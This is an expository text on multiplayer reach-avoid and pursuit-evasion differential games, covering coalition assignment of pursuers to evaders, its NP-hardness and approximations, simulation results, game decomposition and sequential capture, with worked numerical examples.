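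In the plane, a group that can defend a straight border against one evader never needs more than two of its members, because the point closest to the border in the overlap of the evader's discs is either the closest point of a single disc or a corner where two circles cross. *Matching-Based Capture Strategies for 3D Heterogeneous Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Yan, Duan and colleagues, 2019) proves that in three dimensions the group never needs more than three, even when the pursuers differ in speed and capture radius. The overlap is strictly convex, so it has only one point closest to the border, and all the pursuers in the group head for that point.

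### Assigning coalitions

With coalitions, the lines in the graph connect evaders to groups of up to three pursuers. A team of N pursuers has N(N² + 5)/6 such groups, which is 92 for eight pursuers. Let a(s, j) be 1 if group s goes after evader j and 0 if not, with a(s, j) = 0 for groups that cannot stop j. The task is to

maximise Σ a(s, j),

where each evader has at most one group and each pursuer belongs to at most one chosen group. This is an **integer program**, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers.

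Ordinary matching can be solved in polynomial time, but this problem is NP-hard, so no one knows a polynomial-time method for it. Yan and his co-authors prove this by reduction from 3-dimensional matching, in which one must choose triples from a given list so that every item is used exactly once. They turn the first two items of each triple into pursuers and the third into an evader that the two can stop only by working together. The proof allows any list of winning pairs, without showing that the agents could be positioned to produce it, so the problem might be easier for lists that arise from real positions.

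Yan and his co-authors also propose an approximate method that matches single pursuers to evaders first, then pairs of the remaining pursuers, and then triples. Matching single pursuers first can use up a pursuer needed for a pair. Suppose P₁ can stop evader B alone, P₃ and P₄ can stop B together, and only P₁ and P₂ together can stop evader A. The method sends P₁ after B, so A gets through, although P₁ and P₂ could have stopped A while P₃ and P₄ stopped B.

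If every stage finds its best assignment, the result is at least a third of the maximum. The paper treats each stage as a network-flow problem that can be solved in polynomial time, but this conflicts with its hardness proof. The cases in that proof involve only pairs, so the second stage is the entire problem, and an ordinary flow calculation does not prevent two chosen pairs from sharing a pursuer. A cruder rule, which keeps adding any winning group whose pursuers and evader are all unassigned, is certainly fast. Each choice uses at most three pursuers and one evader, so it blocks at most four assignments of the best plan, and the total is at least a quarter of the maximum.

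The exact program is manageable for small teams. Yan and colleagues, in their 2024 work on polygonal obstacles, solve it repeatedly during each chase. Every simulated game took less than one minute, including one with eight pursuers and six evaders. They also send some of the remaining pursuers to join a chase that is already won, which can shrink the area where the capture happens, and others after evaders whose escape is not yet certain.

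The method extends to pursuers that drive cars. A game between two cars and one evader on foot has eight coordinates, so instead of solving the Isaacs equation, Yan and colleagues give each car a region that contains the evader and find conditions under which the overlap of these regions stays clear of the target until capture. Under these conditions, too, no evader requires more than two cars. The cars may also be able to win from other states. They need to know the evader's current heading and speed.

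All these programs count evaders but do not measure how narrowly the pursuers succeed. Suppose two of the pursuers from the first example are on the axis at x = 0 and x = 10, with evaders at (4, 4) and (6, 4). Either pursuer can stop either evader. If each takes the nearer one, both captures happen at least 1.56 above the axis, but if they swap, the evaders can get within 0.53 of it. *Geometric Coherence via Weighted Matching for 3D Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reach-Avoid Games* (2026) addresses this by using the value of each small game as a weight in the matching. Two other papers drop the assumption of a well-informed central planner. *Distributed Attacker Assignment and Interception Control in Multi-Agent Target-Attacker-Defender Games* (2026) concerns distributed assignment, and *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026) concerns defenders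 that receive their information late.

### What happened in simulated games

The table compares how many evaders the pursuers could initially guarantee to stop with how many they stopped in the end.

| Game | Pursuers | Evaders | Guaranteed at the start | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, arena with obstacles | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Yan and colleagues (2019), open space | 8 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
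| Yan and colleagues (2019), bounded region with an exit | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Yan and colleagues (2024), polygonal obstacles | 8 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The pursuers always did better than the guarantee, partly because it gives each pursuer at most one evader, whereas a pursuer that has made a capture can go after another. In the second game, the four evaders guaranteed at the start required seven pursuers, and six evaders were covered later. The evaders also did not play their best. In the first game they took the shortest obstacle-free route to the target, and in the last they moved at random. The final column is therefore weak evidence of what a clever group of evaders could achieve.

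In *Task Assignment for Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games in Convex Domains via Analytical Barriers* (2019), five pursuers with k ≈ 1.43 face six evaders. The best assignment guarantees three captures, two by single pursuers and one by a pair.

These computer simulations use exact positions and no delays, and they do not show how the assignments would work on real vehicles. Weintraub and colleagues describe an early NASA experiment that compared a manually piloted vehicle with an optimally controlled one in a game between one pursuer and one evader. The game's solution gave pilots useful information, but NASA did not yet consider it acceptable for automatic control.

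### When splitting gives the exact value

A matching guarantees the pursuers a result, but does not show that it is the best they can achieve. *Decomposition of Differential Games* (Festa and Vinter, 2014) studies when small games give the exact value of a large one. The large game ends when the state enters any of several sets, such as "pursuer 1 has caught the evader" or "pursuer 2 has caught the evader", and the payoff is the time until then. Let V_j be the value of the game that ends only in set j. The pursuers can always concentrate on one set, so the value V of the large game is at most the smallest V_j.

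Without an opponent, the two are equal, because the best course has to end in one of the sets. With an evader, V can be smaller, because each V_j assumes that the evader faces only one threat.

The smallest V_j can only go wrong at ties, where two or more of the V_j are equal and their minimum has a kink. Let p_j be the gradients of the tied functions there. By the viscosity test, the minimum is a solution if every mixture p of these gradients satisfies

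min_u max_v [1 + p·f] ≥ 0.

If the tied functions are smooth, this condition is also necessary.

Festa and Vinter prove that the condition holds when one pursuer on a line chases several evaders and the game ends with the first capture. Each evader affects only its own V_j, so no evader has to respond to two threats at once. With simple motion, the same answer follows directly in the plane. If every evader runs straight away from the pursuer, the distance to each one shrinks at a rate of at most k − 1, and the first capture happens at the smallest of the times r_j/(k − 1).

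The condition also holds when several pursuers try to overtake one evader on a line, if they all start behind it and can accelerate harder than it can. Full thrust forward is the evader's best reply to each pursuer, so it can respond optimally to all of them at once.

It fails when two pursuers approach from opposite sides. Suppose they start 3 units to either side of an evader on a line, with k = 2. Each alone would need 3 units of time, so the smallest V_j is 3. But running away from one pursuer means running towards the other, so the evader does best to stand still, and they catch it after 1.5. At this tie, the evader's parts of the two gradients point in opposite directions and cancel in an equal mixture. The expression in the test is then −1, which violates the condition. If the distances r₁ and r₂ differ, the evader first runs away from the nearer pursuer until they are equal. The value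 is

V = (r₁ + r₂)/2k

as long as neither distance is more than (k + 1)/(k − 1) times the other. Beyond that, only the nearer pursuer matters and splitting is exact again.

If a game ends only when the state is in all the sets at once, its value is at least the largest V_j, but it can be far greater. Suppose a pursuer with k = 2 has one evader 5 units to its left and another 5 units to its right, and must have both within its capture radius of 1 at the same moment. It could catch either one alone by time 4, but if both run away from it, it never has both within that radius at once. A matching also requires several captures, but separate coalitions make them, possibly at different times, so each coalition can win its own game without affecting the others.

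### One pursuer that must catch everyone

If a single pursuer has to catch several evaders, it must choose an order. In 1979, Breakwell and Hagedorn studied how one pursuer can catch two evaders in succession in the least time.

Evaders can delay the last capture by cooperating. For example, a pursuer with speed 2 starts at (0, 0), and two evaders with speed 1 start at (3, 0) and (4, 0). If both evaders run straight away from the pursuer, it catches the first at time 3 and the second at time 4. If the first evader instead runs at right angles to the x-axis, the pursuer can catch it at (3, √3) at time 1.73. Meanwhile the second evader runs directly away from that point. It is 3.73 from the pursuer at the first capture, so it lasts until time 5.46. Even a pursuer that knew both courses in advance could not finish sooner. The first evader would have no reason to play this way if it cared only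 about its own survival.

M evaders can be captured in M! orders, which is 120 for five evaders and about 3.6 million for ten. A travelling salesman also chooses an order, but the cities don't move, so a planner only needs to track which cities remain and where the salesman is. In the pursuit game, the remaining evaders move during every chase, and their positions depend on all the earlier captures.

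Weintraub and his co-authors distinguish work on "fixed sequence capture" from work on "free sequence capture", in which the pursuer may choose the order. A pursuer can always pick the best fixed order and keep to it, so the time this takes is an upper bound on the time it needs. If it can change the order during the chase, it may finish sooner, just as V can be smaller than every V_j.

Splitting the pursuers does not help when each capture needs all of them. At equal speeds in the open plane, catching one evader takes three pursuers, so three pursuers facing two evaders cannot divide into groups that can each make a capture. *The pursuit problem in n-person differential games* (Grigorenko, 1989) solves a game with three pursuers and two evaders, all with simple motion and the same top speed. It also gives sufficient conditions for several pursuers to succeed against two evaders.
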